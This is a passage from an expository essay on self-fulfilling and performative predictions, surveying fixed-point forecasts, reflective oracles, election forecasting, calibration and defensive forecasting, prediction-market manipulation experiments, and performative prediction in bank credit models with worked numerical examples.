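The theory also works without a separate list of actions. Suppose a robot's motor starts exactly when the robot assigns a probability above three quarters to the motor starting. Whether the robot is certain that the motor will start or certain that it won't, its belief will be correct. The robot can therefore decide whether to move by choosing the belief it prefers.

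Demski doubts, however, that a reasoner could learn the function b from experience, because it sees what happens under the belief it adopted and never what would have happened under the others. The reversed sentence shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the reasoner gives 20% of its trust to the correct hypothesis, under which the sentence is true if p is above one half and false otherwise. It gives the other 80% to a mistaken hypothesis, under which the chance of truth is always half of p. At p = 1, the weighted average is

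0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6,

so certainty that the sentence is true no longer looks like a fixed point. The only one left is p = 0. There, both hypotheses predict that the sentence will be false, and it is false. The reasoner has no evidence against the mistaken hypothesis and may keep it forever, even if it would much prefer the sentence to be true.

Some fixed points are also harder to stay at than others. If a belief is slightly off an attractive fixed point, the world's reaction is closer to that point than the belief was, so correcting the belief moves it back toward the point. Near a repulsive fixed point, the reaction is further from the point than the belief was, so correcting the belief moves it further away. In the newspaper's example, 10% and 90% are attractive and 60% is repulsive. Demski thinks a market could learn attractive fixed points, but warns that these may be terrible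 and the repulsive ones wonderful.

He imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs keep turning out about 5% too low because the forecasts themselves cause runs. Each time the network honestly corrects for this, its higher forecasts cause more runs. It could cut every forecast by 10%, but the forecasts would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers who noticed could reverse the cut.

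One reply to Demski separates choosing a fixed point from predicting. Training adjusts a predictor to reduce its errors, so forcing a false belief on it works against training, and further training may find a way around the change. But a man who expects to stand up and does is just as accurate as one who expects to stay seated and does. Because both beliefs are accurate, something other than accuracy can select one without working against training. According to the reply, whatever makes that choice expresses a preference about what should happen.

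That is right for someone who is already at one of the two fixed points. Between them, errors do push the forecast towards one point or the other, as the news network discovered, and it may be the worse one. Demski and his respondent agree that a system should have some deliberate way of choosing between the points. Demski would also like predictive systems to warn users when any of several forecasts would come true if made, and to leave important choices to people.

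### Oracles that answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses randomness to deal with self-reference. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A typical question is whether a program returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

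Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability greater than 80%, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong, because the program would never return 1. Always answering "no" would also be wrong, because the program would always return 1. But the oracle can randomly answer "yes" 20% of the time. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly 80%, the one case where random answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues give the version with a threshold of 50%, and prove that a single oracle can meet the conditions for all such questions.

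The logical inductor produces nearly the same numbers as the oracle without any randomness. Its price is close to the threshold but rarely needs to equal it, and differences too small for traders to detect replace the oracle's coin flip.

When the program is reversed, the oracle has the same three possibilities that the adapted proof left for the market's price. The reversed program queries the oracle about whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than 50%, then returns 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". An oracle that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" is correct, and one that answers "yes" exactly half the time also meets the conditions.

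Fallenstein and colleagues developed their oracle to study games between programs that try to predict each other. They show that players who use it to choose their best action always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. They also show that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it.

Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Three different oracles can each answer every question about the drivers correctly. Under the first, both drivers keep left, and under the second, both keep right. Under the third, each driver picks a side at random, and they crash half the time.

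Ten years later, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, used reflective oracles to build a large class of strategies for players who learn about each other as they play. The class includes every computable strategy and the best strategy for a player who doesn't know which strategies from the class the others are using. In a known game that repeats forever, such players approach a Nash equilibrium. A program can approximate these strategies ever more closely, though it can't compute how close it has come.

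Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as something that "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. The definition of a reflective oracle guarantees that a consistent set of beliefs exists, but the oracle for keeping left and the oracle for keeping right both satisfy that definition. If each driver consulted a different one, both would be certain of passing safely, and they would collide. To agree on a side, they need something besides a consistent oracle, such as a traffic law.

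## An election forecast that voters read

A published election forecast is a prediction about people who may read it. Some voters may move towards the expected winner (a bandwagon effect), and others towards the expected loser (an underdog effect). Some may stay at home because the race looks settled.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. Two papers from 1954 reached a more hopeful conclusion. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* covered elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* covered economic and social forecasts generally. Both used fixed-point theorems to show that some forecast can remain correct after people have read it and reacted.

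### A forecast that stays correct

Suppose that Reyes and Hale are running for mayor, and that Reyes would get 56% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. There is an underdog effect: for every point by which her forecast share exceeds 50%, she loses half a point. If the forecast is p, her share of the vote is

v(p) = 0.56 − 0.5(p − 0.5).

If the newspaper publishes the 56% from its private polls, the candidate gets 53%, so the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 53% instead, she gets 54.5%, so that forecast is wrong too. A forecast of 54% is correct, because she gets 54% when the newspaper publishes it.

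With a bandwagon effect of the same size, the minus sign before 0.5(p − 0.5) becomes a plus, and the correct forecast is 62%. Publishing it adds six points to her vote, so a forecast can be exactly right and still have changed the result substantially.

The general argument assumes only that the vote share v(p) changes continuously with the forecast p, without jumps. The difference v(p) − p can't be negative when the forecast is 0%, because nobody gets less than 0% of the vote, and it can't be positive when the forecast is 100%. Since the difference is continuous, it must be zero at some forecast from 0% to 100%, and that forecast equals the vote. With more than two candidates, the forecast is a list of shares, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some forecast equals the vote.

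As with the bank run, more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose the bandwagon effect is so strong that each point the forecast is above or below 50% moves Reyes's vote share two points in the same direction, with a floor of 40% and a ceiling of 60%. Forecasts of 40%, 50% and 60% are then all correct, so a newspaper can decide whether Reyes becomes mayor by choosing which of these correct forecasts to print.

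### Jumps, and curves nobody knows

If voters' reaction jumps suddenly at some forecast value, there can be no correct forecast, as in the epidemic example. Suppose some of Reyes's supporters stay at home whenever the forecast puts her above 50%, and she gets 47% of the vote. With any other forecast, all her supporters vote and she gets 53%. The newspaper then can't even name the right winner.

Real electorates probably respond more smoothly than this. Some voters relax when their candidate reaches 52%, others only at 60%, and thousands of different thresholds add up to a nearly smooth curve. Jumps are more likely when one person or organization reacts, such as a party that withdraws its candidate if a forecast puts her below 20%.

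Even with a smooth curve, the forecaster still has to find the fixed point. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) points out that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but didn't give an efficient way to find it. The newspaper knows from the polls that Reyes has 56%. To arrive at 54%, it also needs to know how strong the underdog effect is, and each election shows only how people voted after reading one particular forecast.

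Trial and error works only if the correct forecast is an attractive fixed point, as 54% is. Publishing 56%, then 53%, then 54.5% gets closer to it each time. If the underdog effect took one and a half points from Reyes for each point added to her forecast, the correct forecast would be 52.4%, but it would be a repulsive fixed point. If a newspaper started at 56% and kept publishing the latest result, she would get 47%, then 60.5%, then about 40%, moving further from 52.4% each time.

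### An opponent who reads every forecast

A forecaster who works for many years might hope to do well on average, even if she gets individual elections wrong. The usual minimum standard is calibration. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considered a weather forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability. This forecaster must himself be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. Dawid wondered whether some starting set of beliefs would make him calibrated whatever the weather did, but thought it doubtful.

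Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the question with an example in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast x. The chance is x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x if x is higher. After a forecast of 30% the chance of rain is 80%, and after a forecast of 70% it is 30%. Among the days with any given forecast, the share of rainy days therefore approaches a number different from the forecast. The rule has to jump somewhere, as this one does at ½. A continuous rule would have a fixed point, and a forecaster who always announced that number would be calibrated.

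Dawid described an even simpler opponent in the same year. In a hypothetical election version, one town in a region elects a mayor each week, and a forecaster publishes the probability that the incumbent will win. A bloc of voters large enough to decide every race elects the incumbent when the forecast is below 50% and the challenger otherwise. The forecaster's squared-error penalty is therefore at least 0.25 every week, the same penalty she would get by always forecasting 50% without looking at the candidates.

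Anyone who knows about the bloc can predict the winner of these elections from the morning's forecast, as long as the bloc doesn't read this second prediction too.

### Hiding the draw

For any fixed forecasting rule, some sequence of outcomes will make the forecasts miscalibrated. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster who may randomise can get her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

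A later method of Foster's shows how this can work. The forecaster chooses from the forecasts 0%, 2%, 4% and so on up to 100%. For each one she keeps a running error, which is the number of incumbents who won after that forecast minus the number it led her to expect. This error can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%. If any forecast has an error of zero, she uses it. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has had too many wins and the higher too few.

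Suppose these neighbours are 48%, with an error of +6, and 50%, with an error of −3. She announces 48% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. Let y be 1 if the incumbent wins and 0 if not. The expected product of the old error and the new one is

⅓ × 6 × (y − 0.48) + ⅔ × (−3) × (y − 0.50) = 0.04,

whoever wins. A large positive product would mean that the new error was adding to an old one. The bloc can't bring that about on average, because backing the incumbent makes one running error worse and the other better by nearly the same amount. The remaining 0.04 comes from the gap between 48% and 50%, and a finer grid shrinks it.

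The method depends on keeping the forecaster's randomisation secret. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual opponent as one who sees everything the forecaster does except her randomisation. They also prove that the best calibration error a randomised strategy can guarantee in general against this opponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T forecasts.

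That is a serious restriction for an election forecast. The bloc may know that the odds are one third and two thirds, but the restriction requires it to vote before learning which number was drawn. A newspaper prints the number before the polls open, so voters can read whether it is 48% or 50%, and Dawid's bloc can react to it as before.

### Defensive forecasting

The other solution keeps the forecast public but restricts how it can be tested. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced this approach in 2005 and describe it in *Defensive Forecasting* (2018). They add a gambler, called Skeptic, who bets against the forecasts. Before each forecast, Skeptic announces how many shares S(p) he will buy at every possible forecast p. His gain is S(p)(y − p), where y is the outcome. The only condition is that S must be continuous, so his bet can't jump when the forecast changes slightly.

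The forecaster can then stop him from ever making money:

1. If S(p) is zero at some p, she announces that p, and Skeptic makes no bet.
2. If S is positive everywhere, she announces 100%. Skeptic buys at the full price of $1 and can't gain.
3. If S is negative everywhere, she announces 0%. Skeptic sells for nothing and again can't gain.

Continuity guarantees that one of these cases applies. The logical inductor's algorithm sets prices on the same principle, though for many sentences at once.

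To become calibrated, the forecaster needs a Skeptic who would profit from poor calibration. Vovk and colleagues derive a simple one, whose order adds up past errors and gives more weight to those made at forecasts close to p:

S(p) = Σ exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/4σ²) × (yᵢ − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ and yᵢ are the past forecasts and results, and σ sets how close a past forecast must be to the new one to carry much weight. Suppose that σ is 0.05 and there have been two elections. The forecaster gave the first incumbent a 40% chance and he won, an error of +0.6. She gave the second 60% and he lost, an error of −0.6. If she now forecast 40%, Skeptic would buy about 0.59 shares, because her earlier forecast of 40% was too low. He would sell the same number at 60%. The two errors cancel at 50%, so she announces 50%. If the third incumbent wins, the point where the errors cancel moves to about 55%, and if he loses,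 it moves to about 45%.

This step doesn't require knowing who the candidates are or how voters will respond to the forecast. It works even if the forecast affects the result, because Skeptic makes no bet at 50% and so gains nothing whoever wins.

When the forecaster uses a fine enough version of this method against Dawid's bloc, her forecasts converge to 50%, much as the price of the self-referring sentence converged to 80 cents. Here too, only someone who could read the exact number would notice the bias. Vovk and colleagues say that strict calibration, which allows sharp cut-offs, seems to require randomising.

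### Calibration without knowledge

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes defensive forecasting as bookkeeping. The forecaster picks a measure of error, then makes each forecast so that, whatever happens next, the new error doesn't build on the sum of the old ones. The survey derives methods for calibration, combining experts and estimating quantiles in this way.

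Their simplest example shows that a forecaster can satisfy a judge while knowing very little. Suppose the judge checks only whether the average forecast matches the share of incumbents who win. The defensive method announces 0% in the first election, then repeats the last result, 100% after a win and 0% after a loss. Over T elections, the two averages differ by at most 1/T. If wins and losses alternate, starting with a win, every forecast is wrong and made with complete confidence, but after 100 elections the forecaster has predicted 50 wins, the same number that occurred.

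A forecaster can also promise an upper limit for Reyes's vote share that will hold nine times in ten, and keep that promise without using any election results. She announces a limit of 100% in nine elections out of ten and 0% in the other, which fails as long as Reyes gets at least one vote. Perdomo and Recht call this the most perplexing case of defensive forecasting and conclude that such a guarantee has nothing to do with measuring uncertainty.

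Proper calibration, checked separately at each forecast level, is harder to cheat, but it still isn't evidence of insight, as the constant 38% forecast for Kalshi contracts showed. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and a forecaster who always says 50% is as well calibrated as one who gets every day right. Perdomo and Recht conclude that calibration "doesn't mean much" beyond giving people a shared way to read the numbers.

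Defensive methods can use knowledge if someone supplies it. Skeptic's bets can depend on the polls as well as on the forecast, so that a forecaster who ignores the polls loses money to him. The method can also follow N experts. With squared-error penalties, its average penalty over T elections exceeds the best expert's by at most ln(N)/(2T). If the best of ten experts averages a penalty of 0.10 over 100 elections, the forecaster averages at most about 0.112.

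That guarantee uses the expert's score on elections held after voters had read the forecaster's numbers. If the newspaper had published the expert's numbers instead, some of those elections might have gone differently, and the guarantee doesn't cover those other results.

### Do voters react?

This would matter little for elections if voters ignored forecasts. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes ran the best-known experiments on whether they do, reported in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). The paper examines the shift from reporting polls to reporting a candidate's chance of winning.

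A candidate's expected vote share and her chance of winning can look very different. If her expected share is 52%, with a standard error of two points, her chance of winning is about 84%. A reader who sees only the 84% may think the race is decided, or may mistake it for a vote share and expect a landslide.

Westwood and his co-authors showed people a forecast of a hypothetical race, either as a probability of winning or as a projected vote share. Those who saw a probability were more certain about who would win, and many confused the two kinds of number. In a second experiment, participants played a game in which voting cost money and they earned money if their side won. They voted less often when the stated odds were more lopsided, but projected vote shares had no clear effect. The researchers also found, in survey data from the 2016 presidential election, that people who expected a decisive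 result were less likely to say they had voted.

The experiment on beliefs seems the most solid part, because it only has to show people a number and ask them about it. The game is less like a real election, because a player who pays to vote for an assigned side has no party loyalty, sense of civic duty or other races on the ballot, all of which are reasons people vote even when a race isn't close. The survey result can't separate cause from effect, since people who care less about politics may also think less carefully about how close a race is. It also relies on people's own accounts of their voting, which are often more flattering than the official record. So there is good evidence that forecasts change expectations and some evidence that this lowers turnout, but not enough to draw the curve v(p) for a real electorate.

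### Pushing a market price

When the published forecast is a market price, anyone with money can try to change it. Candidates in earlier American elections bet on themselves to look stronger. Researchers have often assumed that the effects of such bets fade within hours, because other traders notice the wrong price and correct it.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where users trade in a currency they could convert into charitable donations. Many of the markets were about politics, including the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each market to have its price pushed up by five percentage points, pushed down by five, or left alone. Each push cost at most 200 units of the currency, or about $2.

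This opened a gap of ten points between the average prices of the first two groups. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, it would have closed. It narrowed much more slowly:

| Time after the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Rasooly and Rozzi use a model to suggest two reasons why traders may not fully reverse a push to the market price. Traders dislike risk, so they won't stake enough to move the price all the way back. They may also treat the price as information. In the model, if traders fully adopt the market price as their own belief, they don't reverse any of the push.

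Other traders undid more of the push in busier markets. Over the first week, they undid 33% of it in markets with an above-median number of traders and 37% in the quarter of markets with the most traders, compared with 17% in markets at or below the median. They undid 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, which gave them another estimate to check, and 23% elsewhere. Some of these differences are only weakly significant, and the researchers did not assign these market features at random. But the results fit the idea that a price is easier to move when traders have little other information.

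A follow-up covered 110 markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. The researchers moved prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices drifted back, perhaps faster than before. But on each of the six days with complete data, they were still higher on average in the markets the researchers had pushed up than in those they had pushed down.

The typical market in the main experiment had 27 traders. A presidential market with millions of dollars at stake has many more people ready to correct a price, which should make a push fade sooner. But Rasooly and Rozzi point out that a push of the same size would cost far more to make and to undo, and might look like the work of a well-informed trader, so it could last longer. They didn't test this.

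### From a price to a vote

Rasooly and Rozzi measured prices, while the turnout experiments measured reactions to numbers that researchers supplied. A manipulated price can change an election only if the effect on the price lasts until people are deciding whether to vote. Enough of them must see the price, usually through the news, and believe it. Their new expectations must then change what they do, and the changes among one side's supporters must not cancel out those among the other's.

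A calculation with invented figures shows how small the effect can be. Suppose Reyes leads by 505,000 votes to 495,000. Someone pushes her price up by five points, and 3.5 of those points remain a month later. One in ten of her supporters sees the price, and each remaining point lowers turnout among them by a tenth of a percentage point. She loses about 177 votes from a lead of 10,000. The push would decide the election only if the race were already extremely close or the reaction were dozens of times stronger.

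The direction of the effect matters as well as its size. A supporter who buys Reyes shares to make her look like a winner is counting on a bandwagon effect. If a high price makes her voters complacent, his purchase lowers her vote. A bettor who pushes up the price of shares he already holds has the same problem, because the shares pay only if she wins. Unless he can sell them at the higher price before election day, he needs to know at least whether v(p) rises or falls as p increases.

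## A credit model whose predictions change its borrowers

A bank's credit model makes a separate prediction for each applicant, whereas a newspaper publishes one election forecast for everybody. The bank then acts on each prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that estimates an applicant has an elevated risk of default and therefore charges her a high interest rate. The higher payments make her more likely to default. The prediction can affect her even if she never learns what it was, because the effect comes through the interest rate.

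The bank can retrain its model on recent loans every few months. Each new model changes the interest rates, and so changes the next batch of data. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this cycle settles down and how good the final model is.

### From a model to its data

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. The best model is the one with the lowest average loss on that distribution, where the loss is a penalty for errors, such as the squared-error score. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D. For a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts), D(θ) is the distribution of borrowers and outcomes that results when the bank uses that model. The same model always produces the same distribution, but the bank doesn't know the map and sees only loans made under the models it has used.

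Let L(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data from D. The performative risk of a model is its loss on the data its own use produces:

PR(θ) = L(θ, D(θ)).

A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ′)) for every model θ′.

It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that θ produced:

L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ)) for every model θ′.

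A bank that retrains a stable model gets the same model back, so it can check stability by comparing models on loans it already has. To check whether the model is optimal, it would also need to know how borrowers would have behaved under every other model.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show that the two kinds of model can differ with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics fits a simplified Harbour Bank. Some applicants have a patchy credit record (X = 1) and the others a clean one (X = −1). The model predicts a chance of ½ + θX that an applicant will miss a payment, and the bank sets her interest rate accordingly. The actual chance is

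½ + μX + εθX,

where μ is the difference that the records make on their own and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. Take μ = 0.12 and ε = 0.25. If the bank charged everyone the same rate (θ = 0), 62% of applicants with patchy records would miss a payment, and 38% of those with clean ones.

A model trained on those loans predicts that 62% of borrowers with patchy records will miss a payment. The bank then charges these borrowers more, and 65% of them miss one. Retraining raises the prediction to 65%, and 65.75% then miss a payment. Each retraining shrinks the gap to 66% by three quarters. The model is stable at 66%, because that prediction leads to an interest rate at which exactly 66% miss a payment. In general, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), which is 0.16 here.

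The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.24. It predicts 74% for patchy records and 26% for clean ones, while the actual figures are 68% and 32%. Although its predictions are off by six points in both groups, its average squared-error penalty is 0.2212, lower than the stable model's 0.2244.

The expected penalty for a forecast f, when the actual chance is p, is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), and the forecast now affects both terms. Exaggerating adds 0.0036 to the first term, but it raises the chance of a missed payment from 66% to 68%, which makes the outcome easier to predict and reduces the second term by 0.0068.

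"Optimal" therefore means only that the model has the lowest loss, and the loss measures only accuracy. Borrowers with patchy records pay more interest and miss more payments under the optimal model than under the stable one. The bank would also have to know ε to find the optimal model, but it can reach the stable one by retraining, without knowing ε.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that the data respond only moderately to the model. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce must differ by at most εd. This difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

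The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning that its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of change in the parameters. And it must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β when the parameters or a data point move by one unit.

If the bank changes its model by one unit, the data shift by at most ε on average, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. Because the slope rises by at least γ per unit of change in the model, the model with the lowest loss moves by at most εβ/γ. When ε is below γ/β, that move is less than one unit, so each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together.

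Retraining then converges to a single stable model. After t rounds, the distance between the bank's model and the stable one is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the starting distance. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to at most about a thousandth of its starting value, and if it is 0.9, to at most about a third. These figures assume that the bank sees the whole distribution in each round. If it sees only a sample of loans, the number of loans required for the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features.

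Perdomo and colleagues also show that if the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most K when a data point moves by one unit, stable and optimal models are no more than 2Kε/γ apart.

At or above the threshold, retraining can fail even if the other conditions hold. Suppose the bank predicts borrowers' average arrears in hundreds of dollars, and a prediction of θ leads to average arrears of 1 + εθ. With squared-error loss, β equals γ, so the threshold is ε = 1. If ε is 0.5, retraining starting from a prediction of 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If ε is 1, retraining gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable prediction exists. If ε is 1.5, retraining gives 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and so on, moving away from the only stable prediction, −2.

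A weak effect doesn't guarantee convergence on its own either. If the loss is smooth but not strongly convex, retraining can alternate forever between two extreme models, however small ε is.

### The credit simulation

To see how retraining behaves on more realistic data, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank using 18,357 records from a public credit dataset. Each record had ten features, and 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. The bank used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

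Applicants could change three of the features before the bank judged them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they had. Each applicant wanted a low predicted risk but faced a penalty that rose with the square of the change. Their best response was to shift each of these features by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowered the prediction. A larger ε means a smaller penalty for the same change. If ε is 2 and a feature's weight is 0.1, applicants shift it by 0.2 standard deviations.

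Unlike the high interest rate in the lending example, these changes had no effect on who defaulted. They affected only what the bank saw.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. In a version with only two features, retraining settled near the optimal model when ε was small and swung back and forth when ε was large.

The theorem's condition was stricter than necessary. Under the experiment's settings, the threshold was about 0.027 or less, and only one tested value of ε, 0.01, was below it. Perdomo and colleagues also tried a method that adjusts the model by one small step per round instead of refitting it fully. None of the tested values met the theorem's condition for that method, but it still converged when ε was small.

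The borrowers' records were real, but a formula generated their reactions. The results therefore show how retraining performs when reactions have a given strength, but they don't measure how strongly real applicants react to a credit model.

### Retraining towards the worst model

Convergence can also be harmful. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that retraining can converge on the model with the highest performative risk.

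In one version of the example, a model is a number θ between −1 and 1, using it makes every data point z equal 0.8θ, and the loss is 1 − θz + θ²/2. Both β and γ are 1, so ε = 0.8 is below the threshold and retraining converges. Substituting 0.8θ for z gives a performative risk of 1 − 0.3θ², which is lowest at θ = ±1 and highest at θ = 0.

Suppose the bank starts at θ = 1, with a loss of 0.70. On the data from that model, θ = 0.8 would have had a loss of 0.68, so retraining selects it. But once the bank uses the new model, the data change and the loss is 0.81. In every later round, the new model again has a lower loss on the existing data and a higher loss in use. The bank ends up at θ = 0, the only stable model, with a loss of 1.

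The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models still holds, but it is useless here. It only places them within 1.6 of each other, and every model in the range is within 1 of zero.

In this example, the stable model is the worst whenever ε is more than half the retraining threshold. Miller and colleagues show that when ε is below half the threshold, and the distribution map meets a further condition, performative risk is convex. A bank can then approach the optimal model by trying slightly different models and comparing their results in use. If the map has a simple known form, the bank can instead estimate the map and then calculate which model should do best.

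### Jumps and mixtures of models

The retraining theorem requires small changes in the model to have small effects, but many institutions act on cutoffs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed level. A tiny change in a prediction can decide whether a student gets help.

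If outcomes jump in response to a small change in the prediction, there may be no stable model. Suppose they respond as Dawid's bloc of voters did, with a 1 for any prediction below one half and a 0 otherwise. A model retrained on the latest outcome then predicts 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and every prediction is as wrong as possible. Even without jumps, stable models can be hard to find. Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that, above the retraining threshold, finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

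Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the bank choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They prove that a bank can get a stable mixture from any training method with low regret. Regret is the method's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. If the regret over T rounds is R, choosing at random among the T models from those rounds is stable to within about R/T, however borrowers respond.

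In the example with the jump, the bank could predict the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one. Starting from 0, its next predictions are 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on. They stay close to ½, about half the outcomes are 1, and the average squared error approaches ¼. No constant prediction would do better on those outcomes. Choosing at random between 0 and 1 would not be stable, because the squared error would always be 1, while a constant prediction of ½ would have had an error of ¼ on the same outcomes.

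As with the guarantee for a forecaster who follows experts, the comparison uses only the outcomes that the bank's own models produced.

### When only outcomes respond

In the credit simulation, applicants changed their features but not their outcomes. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) studies the opposite case. For instance, a school's prediction about a student can change whether she graduates but not her past test scores.

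If the school helps a student because of a prediction that she probably won't graduate, and she then graduates, the prediction looks wrong. Kim and Perdomo therefore distinguish forecasting, which aims at accuracy, from steering, which aims at good outcomes. Let y be 1 if the student graduates and 0 if she doesn't. A squared-error loss rewards only forecasting, while a loss of 1 − y rewards only steering.

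They propose estimating the chance of the outcome under each possible decision and leaving the choice of goal until later. Suppose a borrower wants $1,000 for a year, and the bank gets nothing back if she defaults. With invented figures, the estimates might be:

| Interest rate | Chance of default | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | $29 |
| 10% | 4% | $56 |
| 20% | 14% | $32 |

A bank that wants the most profit charges 10% and one that wants the fewest defaults charges 5%, but both can use the same estimates. Kim and Perdomo call a model that works for a whole set of goals in this way a performative omnipredictor. For each goal, its decisions must be nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen comparison set. They prove that a reasonably compact omnipredictor exists even if the true relationship between decisions and outcomes is too complicated to learn.

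The learning method needs data from random decisions, but Harbour Bank had reasons for the rate it chose for each borrower, and its old records show only how she behaved at that rate. To learn the whole table, the bank would have to set some interest rates at random, which could be expensive for it and unfair to borrowers.

### Predictions that pass every test

Perdomo also studies the case where only outcomes respond to the forecast. His 2025 paper gives an efficient method for finding forecasts that stay correct, which the 1954 papers lacked. The method works even if outcomes jump at a cutoff, and it meets a stricter standard than overall accuracy.

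An auditor could check the predictions with a list of tests. Each test is a function c(x, p) of a borrower's features x and the prediction p for that borrower, with values between −1 and 1. The predictions pass a test if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. One test might cover only borrowers under 30, and another might give more weight to high predictions. If outcomes are yes-or-no and the predictions pass a suitable list of tests, the auditor can't use their checks to distinguish the actual outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the predicted probabilities.

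To pass, the bank can use defensive forecasting on a long series of borrowers, save the prediction rule from each step, and then pick one of the saved rules at random for every later borrower. With 100 tests, all continuous in the prediction, and a series of a million borrowers, Perdomo's theorem guarantees with 95% probability that every average is within about 0.02 of zero. The bank doesn't need to know how borrowers respond.

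Perdomo then proves that these predictions are performatively stable for squared-error loss if the tests include some based on the rival models. So a bank can always find stable predictions of this kind, but he gives an example in which they are as bad as possible.

Suppose every borrower gets the same prediction. If it is 50% or lower, the actual chance of default is one percentage point higher than predicted, and if it is above 50%, the chance is one point lower. No single prediction is therefore accurate. A model that randomly predicts either 50% or slightly more can be right on average and pass every continuous test to within any tolerance the auditor sets. But its squared error is about 0.25, which is almost the worst possible here. A model that always predicts 0% has an error of only 0.01, because just 1% of borrowers then default.

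Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer outcomes as well as match them. But in his example, always predicting 100% also has an error of 0.01, and 99% of borrowers then default. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish a model under which almost everyone repays from one under which almost nobody does. The bank has to decide which outcome it wants and build that preference into the loss function, as in Kim and Perdomo's approach.

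### Performative power

How much these results matter in practice depends on how much a predictor can change people's behaviour. Performative power measures this as the largest average change that a firm could cause in a group's behaviour with any one of the actions open to it. Researchers choose the group, the set of actions and how to measure the change.

Suppose Harbour Bank could change its interest rates by up to two percentage points, and a rise of one point would increase the chance of a missed payment by three percentage points on average. Its power over missed payments is then at least 0.03, and could be higher if another permitted change had a larger effect. A bank with many competitors would probably have less power than the only lender in town, because its borrowers could go elsewhere. If no available model changed the data, stable and optimal models would be the same.

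*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) treats measuring this power as a causal problem, because it depends on what the same people would have done otherwise. The causal effect of any one action gives a lower bound on the power.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, applied this idea to online search, where performative power is the ability to steer web traffic by rearranging results. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged participants' search results in the background to imitate updates to the search algorithm. They then used tens of thousands of clicks to estimate how the arrangement affected what people clicked on. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' project page *An Engine Not a Camera*, their case study was the European Commission's antitrust investigation of Google over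 its comparison shopping service.

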